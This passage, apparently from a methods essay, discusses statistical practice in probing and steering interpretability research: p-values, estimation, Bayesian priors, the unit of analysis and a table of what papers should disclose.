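Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, criticises the "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS checklist, where a single question about error bars in 2023 grew into detailed instructions in 2024. He concedes that the original question was reasonable, because many machine-learning methods involve randomness and some give wildly different results from run to run.

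Strict rules could also discourage exploratory work. Sion's most useful findings, the insensitive probe and the problem of elimination, came from unplanned analyses. If the field accepted only preregistered tests, it would lose such findings or push authors to present them as planned.

Exploratory work is acceptable if it is labelled as exploratory. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers should keep using intuition as a starting point, then state a falsifiable hypothesis. Their main example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision. Many of these maps hardly changed when researchers randomised the model's weights. They had looked convincing partly because they emphasised edges, which people also notice.

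The steering claim "this vector captures honesty" is too vague to be shown false. A testable version, which also specifies the experiment, is "on datasets not used to build it, this vector raises the share of true answers more than any of 99 random vectors." Conferences can make room for novel ideas that go beyond what a single paper can validate, and for negative results. NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* include a category for each.

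*Mindless Statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2004) criticizes the use of *significance thresholds* in a "null ritual," in which researchers test against zero effect at the 5% level without thinking about what they expect or what size of effect matters. A threshold also sharply separates results with nearly the same evidence. If five models all show a gain, adding a sixth that does too can make a sign-flip test significant, but one more model isn't enough to establish a doubtful claim.

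However, dropping p-values altogether would remove a useful check. Sion's text classifier and Luo and colleagues' sign-randomised vectors were informative because the researchers had said in advance what the result had to beat. A threshold set in advance is most useful when a decision depends on it, such as whether to rely on a probe as a monitor. Otherwise, reporting the exact p-value and the number of units is enough.

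*Estimation* prioritizes the size of the effect. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) has researchers define the quantity they want to estimate as an average score over stated sets of inputs and interventions, then report an interval for it. Unlike ordinary intervals, these remain valid if researchers check results as they arrive and stop when they like. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, checking for significance after each of ten equal batches raises the chance of a false positive to about 19%.

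*Bayesian methods* combine the data with a prior, a distribution describing which effects were plausible beforehand. Suppose the running example gives an average gain of 8 points with a standard error of 4.1, which is just short of significance. If the researchers expected gains centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the combined estimate is 4.8 points, with a 95% range from −1.4 to 11.0 and a 93% probability that the true average is positive. This prior pulls the noisy estimate towards zero, which counteracts the exaggeration in small studies. With a prior standard deviation of 20 points, the estimate would be 7.7 points, so authors need to report the prior and try others.

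Neither approach solves the problem of the unit of analysis. A Bayesian analysis would be as overconfident as a p-value if both used a standard error that treats all 8,000 measurements as independent.

Critics can also object that error bars take too much computing. According to a copy of the NeurIPS instructions titled *paper information checklist*, authors may answer "no" and give this reason. It is a fair reason for not retraining a large model ten times, but a weak one for most probing and steering studies, because researchers can calculate an interval over items or datasets from the results they already have.

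### Why per-item results matter

Readers can rarely correct an analysis using only summary statistics. For example, they would need the outcome of every trial to account for repeated prompts in Laurent and colleagues' z-tests.

Checking a paper's code and data can also reveal errors that are not visible in its text. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tests an automated evaluator that runs the code behind interpretability studies. In one repository, the code calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples, and the evaluator's value differed by more than 8%. Human experts found 20 problems that the evaluator missed, taking 2.2 hours per task on average. The evaluator also sometimes accepted a broad similarity in a new model, such as early layers playing the same role, as evidence that a finding generalised, but the experts considered this insufficient.

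When authors can't release their full results, as with private medical messages, they can leave out the texts and publish a table of scores with an anonymous identifier for each item, template, dataset and model. The identifiers let readers regroup the data and repeat the tests.

### What a paper should disclose

No experiment has shown that following a list of reporting rules makes probing or steering results more likely to replicate. Some rules are based on experiments that show what goes wrong when papers omit the required information, while others are judgements about what readers need.

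| Disclose | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and its level | Whether a fixed probe or vector, a mapped one or a method transfers; whether to new items, wordings, datasets or models; whether the claim is about prediction or causation | Judgement; the coders in the claims review agreed too little to settle it |
| Numbers at each unit | Items, templates, datasets, models and model families | Experiments and theory; results varied widely between datasets in David and colleagues |
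| Split | Which related items stayed together, and how the authors checked for duplicates | Experiments; holding out whole datasets lowered AUROC in all four of Fomin's models |
| Selection steps | Every layer, strength, threshold and exclusion tried, and the data used to choose | Theory and experiments; Henry's result changed sign with the list of models |
| Controls | The kind and number of controls, whether they went through the same selection, and any positive control | Experiments; relabelled answers and random networks overturned apparent successes |
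| Test | Unit of analysis, exact p-value, family of comparisons, and what the authors fixed in advance | Theory for the unit; judgement for the threshold and for preregistration |
| Effect sizes with intervals | Raw effect, native result, side effects, and anti-steerable share or detection rate | Experiments for going beyond the average; judgement for which measures to put first |
| Failed settings | Models, datasets and strengths that did not work, missing grades, and planned tests left unrun | Experiments; Da Silva and colleagues found many failures in new models |
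| Per-item results | Scores for every item and condition with group identifiers, plus code | Mostly judgement, with some support from *The Story is Not the Science* |
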